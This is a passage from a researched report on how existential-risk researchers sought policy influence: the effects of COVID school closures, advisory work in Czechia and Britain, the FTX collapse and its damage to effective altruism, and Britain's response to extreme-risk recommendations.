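The most important correction came from the same group. In *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) studied the second wave in 114 regions of seven European countries. They found that closing all schools and universities reduced R by only 7%, compared with the group's earlier estimate of 38%. The difference matters a great deal to a minister. If R stood at 1.7, about the average peak in that wave, a 38% reduction would bring it down to 1.05,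 but a 7% reduction would leave it at 1.58.

The first estimate may still have been right for the spring of 2020. By autumn, schools had testing, ventilation and smaller groups, so closing them prevented less infection, and closures no longer shocked everybody into being more careful. The *Science* paper included a warning that the effects might change. But it appeared in the middle of the second wave, when its figure for schools was already out of date, and the better figure came out in October 2021.

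Four members of the Imperial team co-wrote the second study. This is better evidence that epidemiologists accepted the group, which came largely from machine learning and philosophy institutes, than the number of people who shared its first paper online. The group had also followed Ballantyne's advice to trespassers by including co-authors from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine on its first paper.

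Reviews of the wider evidence support the combined effect of the measures more firmly than the estimates for individual ones. The Royal Society (2023) concluded that packages of measures had been "unequivocally effective" at reducing infections. Research Professional News summarised the same review as finding that individual measures had a positive but limited effect. *Estimating the causal impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 spread* (2025), a study of seven EU countries, found only moderate effects over the whole period from 2020 to 2022. It recommended correcting for factors that change over time and affect both policy and infections. For example, governments tend to impose restrictions when cases are rising, and people then become more cautious anyway. Chirag Patel and Eran Bendavid went further in an article excerpted by Harvard's department of biomedical informatics,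 questioning whether the data supported scientists' bold claims about school closures and bans on gatherings.

### What the team gave up to publish in *Science*

The other half of the first draft measured how burdensome people found each measure, which a government choosing between closing bars and closing schools needs to know as well as how many infections each prevents. The team surveyed 474 Americans online. Each question offered six combinations of a measure and a duration, such as a month without bars, and respondents picked the most and the least burdensome. The team then compared the answers with each measure's effect on R. Closing only high-risk businesses struck a good balance between burden and effect, while stay-at-home orders imposed a high burden for little extra benefit.

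None of this appeared in *Science*. By 23 July 2020 the preprint's title, *The effectiveness of eight nonpharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in 41 countries*, no longer mentioned burden. In *How we failed*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) explained that the survey gave reviewers too much to attack, because the burden estimates looked subjective and the method came from economics, which reviewers of an epidemiology paper did not know well. Kulveit thought a less prestigious journal would probably have accepted the full version, but with much less impact.

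The reviewers also resisted the use of superforecasters. According to Kulveit and Leech, the reviewers considered it unrigorous to get a number by asking people who are good at guessing, but accepted numbers from weak theoretical arguments or a simple average of past studies. Kulveit and Leech thought the reviewers were enforcing the habits of their discipline. That is plausible, although the reviewers have not given their side. There is also a reasonable case for caution, because another team can repeat an average of past studies exactly but cannot repeat the judgement of a particular group of forecasters.

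The survey also had faults. The team discarded 140 of the 474 responses as inconsistent, and it applied American preferences to mostly European data. It designed and carried out the whole cost analysis in under three weeks. Leech later wrote on his website that it "wasn't good enough for the final paper", which puts more of the blame on the team than *How we failed* does. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly done it well since.

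Cash and colleagues found that making advice more credible can make it less relevant to the people who need it, and this seems to have happened here. Scientists had more reason to trust the published paper than the draft, but a minister could no longer use it to compare how much the restrictions burdened the public.

### Prague

Kulveit had his most direct influence in his own country. In March 2020 he helped design the Czech contact-tracing system. Later he sat on a small committee that devised PES, an index of epidemic risk for tightening or relaxing restrictions as the numbers changed. From March to June 2021 he helped run a scientific advisory group modelled on the British one. He estimated that he spent between the high tens and low hundreds of hours in meetings with government members. The advisory group could judge an analysis on its quality without waiting months for a journal to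 publish it, so the team no longer faced the obstacle that had made it lose its survey.

He also built a public following. By his account, most of the Czech journalists who covered COVID followed his Facebook page, along with perhaps a fifth of the politicians, advisers and commentators active on social media. About half a million people, 5% of the population, read his most popular newspaper article. He turned down nearly all invitations to speak live on television after trying it once and deciding he was bad at it.

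It is much harder to say whether the advice saved lives. Czechia did well in the first wave, but a reader of *What we tried* pointed out that by April 2022 it had recorded 3,694 deaths per million people, the ninth highest rate in the world, compared with 2,414 in Britain. Kulveit replied that he had little influence on the first wave and could take no credit for it. In the later waves the health minister changed four times, and some ministers were much more interested in outside advice than others. He also called the ranking misleading, because many countries counted deaths less completely. He cited a study of excess deaths in *The Lancet* and said Czech mortality was average or slightly better compared with the rest of Eastern Europe.

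He was right to object to the ranking, because excess deaths are a fairer measure than reported deaths. But Eastern Europe did badly as a region, so a country can match its neighbours and still have handled the epidemic poorly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of one adviser, which would require knowing which decisions he changed, and he had agreed not to disclose those.

### London and Washington

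In Britain, ideas reached the government by a much shorter route. Dominic Cummings, the chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, read LessWrong, a website used by the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism. Kulveit and Leech credit LessWrong with influencing British policy through him alone. They do not name a decision he made differently because of something he read there, so the claim is hard to assess. Such a route is fast, and the writers need no credentials if the reader trusts them. But it is fragile because it depends on one person, and Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020. Nobody had appointed the people he was reading or could hold them responsible for bad advice.

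CSER used more conventional channels. Its researchers helped compile a list of 275 ways to reduce transmission, which newspapers and broadcasters covered widely. One researcher advised the Liberal Democrats, a small opposition party, on how to leave lockdown without neglecting civil liberties. The centre reported positive responses from Ireland's chief scientific adviser and from the head of the British government's Behavioural Insights Team. These contacts show that CSER had access, but give little indication of whether policy changed.

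The United States seemed to be the easiest place for existential-risk researchers to advise the government. Rationalists there had argued for masks in February 2020, while the CDC did not recommend them to the public until 3 April. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was a major funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose staff presumably knew people at the top health agencies. Kulveit and Leech considered it a failure that so little came of these connections.

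Manheim's experience suggests one reason. He had discussed pandemic plans with senior people at the CDC a few years earlier, had seen its handbooks, and was confident that it would cope. When a post on LessWrong attacked the agency, he argued that the post could lead to deaths and that the site should take it down. He later apologised. He had also been dismissive of masks, partly because most experts were. His contacts at the CDC led him to trust it when he needed to doubt it, and didn't enable him to change what it did.

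There were also formal channels, but academic forecasters who had worked with the CDC for years already occupied them. In 2019 the agency designated two centres of excellence for influenza forecasting, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, had worked on epidemic forecasts since 2012. A newcomer with a better idea would have had to compete with people the agency had known for most of a decade.

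The campaign that did the most to spread mask-wearing in the West may not have needed officials. After people across Czechia took up home-made masks within about a week, Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer with no link to LessWrong, promoted them internationally through his campaign #masks4all. Kulveit and Leech thought the campaign probably brought masks to Western countries weeks sooner, though they conceded that this is hard to prove.

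### The community's own mistakes

Kulveit and Leech also found that many rationalists and effective altruists had protected themselves early and sensibly but were slow to relax when the evidence changed. Some still avoided fairly safe outdoor activities after vaccination. Others saw official bodies make serious mistakes and stopped learning anything from those bodies, an error Kulveit and Leech call inverse gullibility. The Food and Drug Administration's summaries of COVID research, for example, were often good even when its policy guidance was not. Kulveit and Leech warned that people who assume governments always lie will be bad at finding what governments can usefully do.

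Readers disputed parts of the list. One objected that the community was still underestimating long COVID in 2022. Another noted that the link offered as proof that the community was right about masks early led to a short question with a single reply, though others then supplied better examples. A third wanted a more critical review that compared effective altruists with people outside the movement. The third reader seems right, because insiders wrote the list and mainly complained that people had not listened to the community enough.

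### Did reputations carry over?

The pandemic offers two tests of whether a reputation earned in one field carries over to another. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington was highly regarded for its Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much death and disability each illness causes in each country. The Gates Foundation has committed at least $400 million to it. Kulveit and Leech judge that when IHME began to forecast COVID deaths, its numbers became the second most influential of the first wave, after Imperial's.

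The two authors call IHME's record on COVID "notorious" and think it probably misled policy seriously. They ran a rival forecasting project and give no figures, but at least one well-known IHME forecast supports their criticism. In early April 2020 IHME projected about 60,000 American deaths by August, and the country passed that number before the end of April. Officials had trusted IHME to forecast deaths because it had a good record of estimating past ones, which looked like a similar task. But estimating past deaths means reconciling incomplete records, while forecasting them requires a model of how infection spreads and how people react. IHME was still good at estimating past deaths, and it produced the *Lancet* study that Kulveit cited in Czechia's defence.

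Trusting IHME at the outset was defensible. One reader of *How we failed* argued that a cautious funder might reasonably prefer an institute with a long record to a new group with none. But it would be a mistake to keep giving that record the same weight once the forecasts could be checked directly against weekly death counts.

Several members of the EpidemicForecasting team later became prominent in AI. Sören Mindermann became scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report. In 2024 he and Jan Brauner published in *Science* again, in an article on managing extreme AI risks written with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Mrinank Sharma led a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

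Brauner, Mindermann and Kulveit would probably have had careers in AI without their work on COVID. Brauner and Mindermann already belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford in 2020, and Kulveit was working on alignment before the pandemic and went back to it afterwards. Their later careers therefore don't show that their COVID work led people to trust them on AI. Better evidence would be someone who appointed or consulted them on AI citing that work as a reason, but no such case appears in the project's own accounts. The pandemic may still have helped them in other ways, since they learned to run a large team under pressure and a paper in *Science* helps a researcher's career. Even if an official did count the COVID work in their favour, a single success in another field should raise trust only modestly, as the earlier calculation showed.

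### A team on call

Kulveit concluded that the next crisis would need a team that already existed. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) proposed an Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team (ALERT). It would have 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, each at least 90% likely to be free at two days' notice. A dormant organisation, already registered in several jurisdictions and holding some money, would be ready to employ them. A small permanent staff would watch for emergencies and run an exercise of one or two weeks every year. Kulveit and Leech thought EpidemicForecasting had worked only because its core members already knew each other, and that it had been short of people who could both do research and manage a project.

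The ALERT proposal listed credibility, or the ability to signal it, among the things the team must have before a crisis begins. The plan for gaining it relied mainly on contacts. ALERT would keep a record of every expert, official and regulator its members knew, because it could not influence policy without this network. Manheim's experience suggests that knowing officials may not be enough. A reader also asked for "hingey", the proposal's word for important periods, to be replaced with "critical juncture", a term that "doesn't sound silly" and that political scientists would recognise.

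By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and about 50 candidate reservists, and was far along in hiring a director. It had decided not to work on nuclear war for the time being, partly because outsiders with research and data seemed unlikely to influence great powers. It is unclear what ALERT did after that. Sentinel, a group that appealed for funding in November 2024, combined forecasting and emergency response in a similar way. Forecasting may also help such groups gain credibility, because officials can check a public record of forecasts before an emergency.

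### From pandemics to AI

Kulveit had hoped to learn something about AI from the pandemic. In *Hinges and crises* (2022), he argued that COVID is a useful model for an AI crisis that unfolds over weeks or years, is at least partly visible, and gives governments some role. Policies nobody would have considered before, such as closing borders and paying large numbers of people to stay at home, became possible within weeks. The comparison fails if an AI system becomes uncontrollable within hours.

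Some AI safety researchers drew a bleaker lesson. They had hoped that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would shock governments into controlling dangerous AI. But COVID killed millions of people, and by 2022 governments had still not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to study it. These researchers argued that such a ban should be easier than controlling AI, because the work mostly depends on public money and few people have a stake in it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and its danger is harder to picture. The researchers concluded that if governments could not agree on the ban after a real disaster, nobody should rely on them to control AI.

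Critics replied that this puts too much weight on one example. Governments are large and their performance varies, so they may handle one problem well after failing at an easier one. They fixed their computers before the year 2000, helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and paid for the search for asteroids. Advocates of pandemic preparedness also had only a couple of years to campaign, whereas campaigners in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. They still got $30 billion for preparedness into President Biden's spending plans, but lacked the public support to keep it there when Congress cut the bill.

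The pessimists answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these tasks, so a government would have to do better than governments ever have. The two sides disagree about how difficult AI is, and the response to COVID cannot settle that. The example of gain-of-function research has also changed, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for the dangerous kinds until a new policy was in place. That is weaker than an international ban, but it is more than the pessimists had seen in 2022. However, it came five years after the pandemic began, and a similar delay might be far too long in an AI crisis.

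## The FTX collapse and the researchers it had funded

A lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics backed the campaign for $30 billion of pandemic preparedness. Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran the group with support from his older brother Sam, who had become a billionaire through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the spring of 2022, a political committee that Sam financed spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn campaigned on preventing pandemics and lost. By the end of the year, FTX was bankrupt, police had arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, and many existential-risk researchers had to explain why they had taken his money.

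### Where the money came from

Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement before he was rich. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, he met the philosopher William MacAskill in 2013, while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill, who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), urged him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried launched Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been CEA's chief executive, and they planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Two of the movement's donors, Luke Ding and Jaan Tallinn, supplied the initial funding. Ding invested $6 million, and Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, lent $110 million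 worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The EA Forum's page on the foundation dates the fund's launch to late February 2022. The fund planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser.

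The Future Fund gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and $13.9 million to CEA. Kulveit's trouble paying for a COVID forecast had shown why researchers would welcome a fast funder. FTX and Alameda also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and the bankruptcy administrators later sold those shares for about $1.3 billion.

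### The collapse

FTX let Alameda use billions of dollars of customer deposits that it was supposed to keep safe. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, more than $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

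The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that some grantees never received the money they were promised, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

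American bankruptcy law often lets administrators recover gifts that a company made while it was insolvent, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of value in return. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed CEA and several other projects, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million. This was as much as the charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to their December 2023 announcement of the settlement, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The estate also went to court for records of $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

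Within days of the collapse, MacAskill posted *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) on Twitter. He wrote that if FTX had misused deposits, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him as well as the customers, and had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the ends justify the means, and pointed to books and guidelines in which he and others had already rejected it. The statement did not address readers' questions about what checks he had made before advising the Future Fund, or whether he had known about a dispute at Alameda in 2018.

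### Warnings from Alameda

In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to step down. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four resigned, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

TIME's reporter interviewed seven people and read documents from the period. Four of them said that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, about Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics. The warnings also covered his alleged sexual relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In an email that TIME saw, a senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective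 Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported part of this in the week after the bankruptcy.

Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, but MacAskill continued to support him. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

Nobody told these leaders about a specific crime, and TIME reported no allegation that they had committed one. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after most of the warnings. One of the employees who quit in 2018 gave a more mixed account of Bankman-Fried in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. This employee thought he was a bad chief executive who kept poor accounts, but said he had not stopped departing staff from criticising him and had paid out an equity stake he could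 probably have withheld.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that the charity had summarised the findings accurately. The charity did not publish the full report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The finding does not settle TIME's main charge, because a leader could have known that Bankman-Fried was dishonest without knowing that he was stealing.

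### Was the fraud evidence about the movement?

Within days of the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence. He said this made him doubt their ability to predict existential risks in general.

The usual reply is that FTX deceived recipients as it deceived everyone else, including professional investors who had put nearly $2 billion into the company and had more access to its accounts and more reason to read them. This is a good defence of a researcher who applied for a grant in 2022 and had never met Bankman-Fried. It is weaker for the few leaders who had heard from his former colleagues, because they knew things about his character that most investors did not and lent him their own reputations.

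Those leaders could still reasonably have thought that fraud was unlikely. Suppose that one in 200 young financial firms is a major fraud, and that a founder's colleagues are ten times as likely to give such warnings about a fraudulent firm as about an honest one. The warnings would then raise the chance of fraud from 0.5% to about 5%. But by the reasoning Price applied to catastrophes, a 5% chance was enough to justify asking for independent directors and audited controls, or at least not vouching for Bankman-Fried to Musk. The former Alameda employee drew a similar lesson and recommended checking donors routinely, even when no one has noticed a warning sign.

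Critics also saw the fraud as evidence against effective altruist ethics. Many effective altruists are sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda when it collapsed, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into this view. Her testimony is the most direct evidence that his philosophy played a part in the fraud. However, he had told a journalist soon after the bankruptcy that much of his talk about ethics was a front, so his motives remain uncertain.

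The ethical charge against effective altruists depends on details of the FTX case, such as Ellison's testimony and the fact that effective altruists founded Alameda and were its first staff. A commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) instead argued from statistics, writing that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population yet had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever. This is weak evidence because a single case exceeds 10% of any list with fewer than ten entries. The commenter also chose the group after the fraud, and the people behind any large fraud will belong to some small group.

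MacAskill said little in public about FTX until the spring of 2024. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he explained that his own lawyers had advised silence, and that Mintz thought a draft post might influence other witnesses and had hinted that it might resign if he published it. In an interview with Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, he discussed the red flags he might have noticed. The legal advice was probably sound for him personally, but as a result TIME's article was for a year the most detailed public account of what the movement's leaders had known.

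### Morale inside the movement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed the movement in December 2022. The 1,312 respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. According to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. The crisis had given 58% concerns about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% said it had given them concerns about its principles.

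The half-point figure understates dissatisfaction, because people who are very dissatisfied with a movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys. Respondents who prioritised longtermist causes were less concerned than those who favoured work on poverty, although most of the Future Fund's money had gone to longtermist work.

Behaviour changed more than stated opinions did. New pledges to donate a share of income through Giving What We Can, one of the movement's main organisations, fell by about 70% between 2022 and 2023. The movement's newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month after it. Some of this decline probably reflects the loss of FTX's money and the end of publicity for MacAskill's August 2022 book.

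A year later morale was slightly worse. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people conducted between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 in the earlier survey. Almost a third had stopped using the term "EA" while still promoting the same ideas, and 41% agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, while 22% named how the movement chose its priorities. In the movement's larger 2024 survey, average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 7.16 recorded in 2022.

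### The public and the elite

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so FTX could not have lowered their opinion of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports that polling between May 2022 and October 2023 found no dramatic rise in awareness. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults from February to April 2025 and also asked about invented names, to measure how many people claim to recognise things that don't exist.

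| Name | Share of US adults who said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom | 1–2%, about the same as an invented person |

FTX was much better known than effective altruism, the movement it had funded. When the researchers asked people to explain effective altruism, only 1 to 2% could do so even roughly.

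Opinion among the few who did know the movement is harder to measure. Rethink Priorities reported in *Pulse 2024* that 51% of the people who could clearly explain it felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. Fewer than 1% of the 4,890 adults surveyed could do so, so these percentages describe only a few dozen people. In the 2025 survey, people who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. FTX may have caused the difference, but people who follow financial news may already have liked effective altruism less.

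These few people matter disproportionately because awareness was highest among people with high incomes and degrees, especially from elite universities, and officials and journalists often come from these groups. TIME's articles show how far press coverage moved. In August 2022 the magazine published a long and largely favourable article headlined "Want To Do More Good? This Movement Might Have the Answer", and seven months later it published its investigation. Some effective altruists heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX's collapse, but this is hearsay, and no survey compares what officials thought of existential-risk researchers before and after the collapse.

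### Bostrom, OpenAI and Oxford

The field suffered further harm in January 2023, when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, published an email he had written in 1996. He published it with an apology because he had heard that someone else was about to release it. In the email he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting, but critics objected that his apology left open whether genes explain differences between groups. The email had no bearing on his arguments about AI, but it damaged his legitimacy because he claimed to speak for the interests of all humanity and had written about part of it with contempt. Hardly any Americans knew his name, so most of the damage was probably among academics, students and funders.

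On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators saw the decision as an attempt by the movement to slow AI down. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they gave employees and investors no evidence to justify the decision. Toner did not explain it in detail until six months later, when she described information that Altman had withheld from the board. A law firm's review concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. The episode still gave opponents an example of effective altruists using power badly.

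The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The freeze began before the FTX collapse and the publication of the email, so neither could have started the conflict, although both may have made the institute harder to defend. Its researchers found other jobs but lost the Oxford name, which officials could use as a proxy for the quality of their work.

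### Attempts at repair

Effective Ventures made the most concrete changes. It tightened its checks on donors, hired more lawyers and rewrote its main policies. It also decided to split up, making CEA, Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours independent organisations over one to two years. Separate boards make it less likely that one bad donor or legal dispute will silence the whole movement, although they would not have stopped several leaders from trusting the same friend.

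Other people and organisations distanced themselves from the movement's name. This protects researchers from an association that has little to do with their research, but if the connection is real, hiding it can give audiences a new reason to doubt their honesty. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". Critics found this evasive because several of the company's founders and early investors had close ties to the movement.

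In March 2024 researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere issued a statement to set out what their field stood for (CSER, 2024). Its 27 signatories promised high standards of openness and accountability. They acknowledged that eminent academics had wrongly predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, that others had warned of human "degeneration", and that the resulting campaigns had done tremendous harm. They also argued that everyone must have a say in how society responds to a danger, and that concern for the future must not mean neglecting present injustice. The signatories included the astronomer Martin Rees, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tallinn, and Toby Ord, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement.

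The statement directly addressed the charge that the field ignores the people it claims to protect. It did not mention FTX or effective altruism, set rules about donors, or provide a way to tell whether a signatory had kept to it.

There is little evidence that any of these efforts changed outsiders' minds. Satisfaction inside the movement had recovered by 2024, but that measure leaves out the people who had left. Public awareness of FTX fell by three percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, so some of the damage may fade as people forget. Opponents of AI regulation in Washington still used the movement's name against researchers.

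The growing demand for advice on AI also makes it hard to tell whether the repairs worked. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and governments soon wanted advice from people who had studied the risks of AI for years, many of whom had taken effective altruist money. Officials may have consulted them because trust had recovered, or because there were few other specialists.

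## Britain: from university centres to the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 Britain set up the first government institute for testing the most advanced AI models, and the institute hired several people who had studied the dangers of AI at universities and companies. By then, existential-risk researchers in Cambridge and Oxford had spent about a decade trying to influence the British state by slower means, with modest results.

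### Evidence, briefings and a parliamentary group

Anyone may send written evidence to a parliamentary committee's inquiry, and the committee calls some witnesses to answer questions. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues presented CSER's recommendations to a House of Lords inquiry into national risks. They urged the committee to study how hazards interact with weak points in society, such as the power and food systems, instead of studying each hazard alone. They also wanted regular, open horizon scanning, and checks for risk at the earliest stages of buying military technology.

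Their centre had earlier proposed an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, and MPs and peers had formed one by 2018. Such informal groups can invite speakers and publish reports but have no power over bills or budgets, so this one gave researchers little more than an audience.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works directly with officials. Its biosecurity adviser Sophie Rose told a UK Parliament committee that it is an independent think tank in Whitehall, with teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-wrote CLTR's 2021 report *Future Proof*. CLTR's *Our Work* lists its activities over three months in spring 2024. It wrote a brief on AI companies for the science department, sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments, joined a round table with the science secretary and briefed the Labour opposition. Outsiders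 cannot tell which comments changed anything because they cannot see the drafts.

### What officials thought of catastrophic risk

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held between late 2019 and 2020, with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and campaign groups.

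Most already believed that governments were unprepared. Early in 2020, a UN official said of pandemics that if a crisis came tomorrow, it would be too late. Several expected improvements only after a disaster. They blamed competition between states, annual budgets and overwork, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

The interviewees hesitated more over the researchers' language and the scale of their proposals. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and recommended "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years he could mention existential risk to a general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Those who dealt with specific problems distrusted grand new systems, and when asked about distant threats, they soon turned to what they could do now by extending existing practice. Similarly, a health official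 who asks a finance ministry to fund "preparedness" has to say what it means and what return it will bring.

One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide in Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to ethics research. He said the aide's boss neither cared about the issue nor understood it. As at Google in 2018, success did not require convincing the person in charge.

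Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and those people's contacts, so the group was probably friendlier to the subject than most officials. They did not claim that the group could represent all policymakers.

### Which recommendations reached adopted text?

COVID-19 damaged the credibility of the government's own risk experts. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled an official saying that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. Planners had expected a new coronavirus to cause up to 100 deaths, but COVID-19 had caused about 211,000.

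Arbuthnot chaired the committee that had received CSER's evidence. One of its 12 members was Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, so the field had a say in the recommendations as well as the evidence. Rees owed his seat in the Lords to his scientific career, making this one of the clearer cases of a reputation in one field giving someone access in another. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the official assessment handled cascading and long-term risks badly and was biased against unlikely but very damaging events. CSER had argued much the same about cascades, but the committee had 99 written submissions and 85 witnesses, and others may have said so too. The report also quoted Cassidy Nelson on how fast the technology for biological weapons was advancing. Nelson had co-led the biosecurity team at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to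 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*.

The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) answered all 30 recommendations. Ministers accepted nine outright, agreed with 18 in principle, put off one and rejected two. These figures overstate the committee's influence, because ministers said their own reviews had already identified many of the same improvements. When they accepted a proposal for a new ministerial subcommittee, for instance, they said they had already created it.

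| Recommendation | What the government did | Can it be traced? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over five years instead of two (Lords, 2021) | Agreed to do so where possible, but not for malicious threats | Yes, although the Royal Academy of Engineering also reviewed the method |
| Have outsiders audit biosecurity work (CLTR, 2021) | Created an external advisory board in 2023 | Probably; officials had consulted CLTR |
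| Renew the biosecurity strategy (Lords, 2021) | Published a new one in 2023 | No; ministers had already promised it |
| Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons (CLTR, 2021) | Promised in 2022 to keep human political control of them | No; the promise is weaker, and other groups had wanted it too |
| Create an independent resilience office under a chief risk officer (Lords, 2021) | Put off a decision, then appointed a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office | Not adopted in this form |
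| Regulate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA (CLTR and CSER, 2023) | Issued voluntary guidance in 2024 | Only in part |

The best evidence of influence concerns biosecurity. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* set a goal of making the country resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) compared the strategy with what CLTR and CSER had asked for. They found that it included several of these requests: a lead minister, a senior official answerable for delivery, a council of outside experts and a monitoring network meant eventually to detect unknown pathogens. They had sent in evidence and attended round tables with the team that wrote the strategy. Their advice could plausibly have influenced it, but they were assessing their own influence,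 and other advisers had asked for some of the same things.

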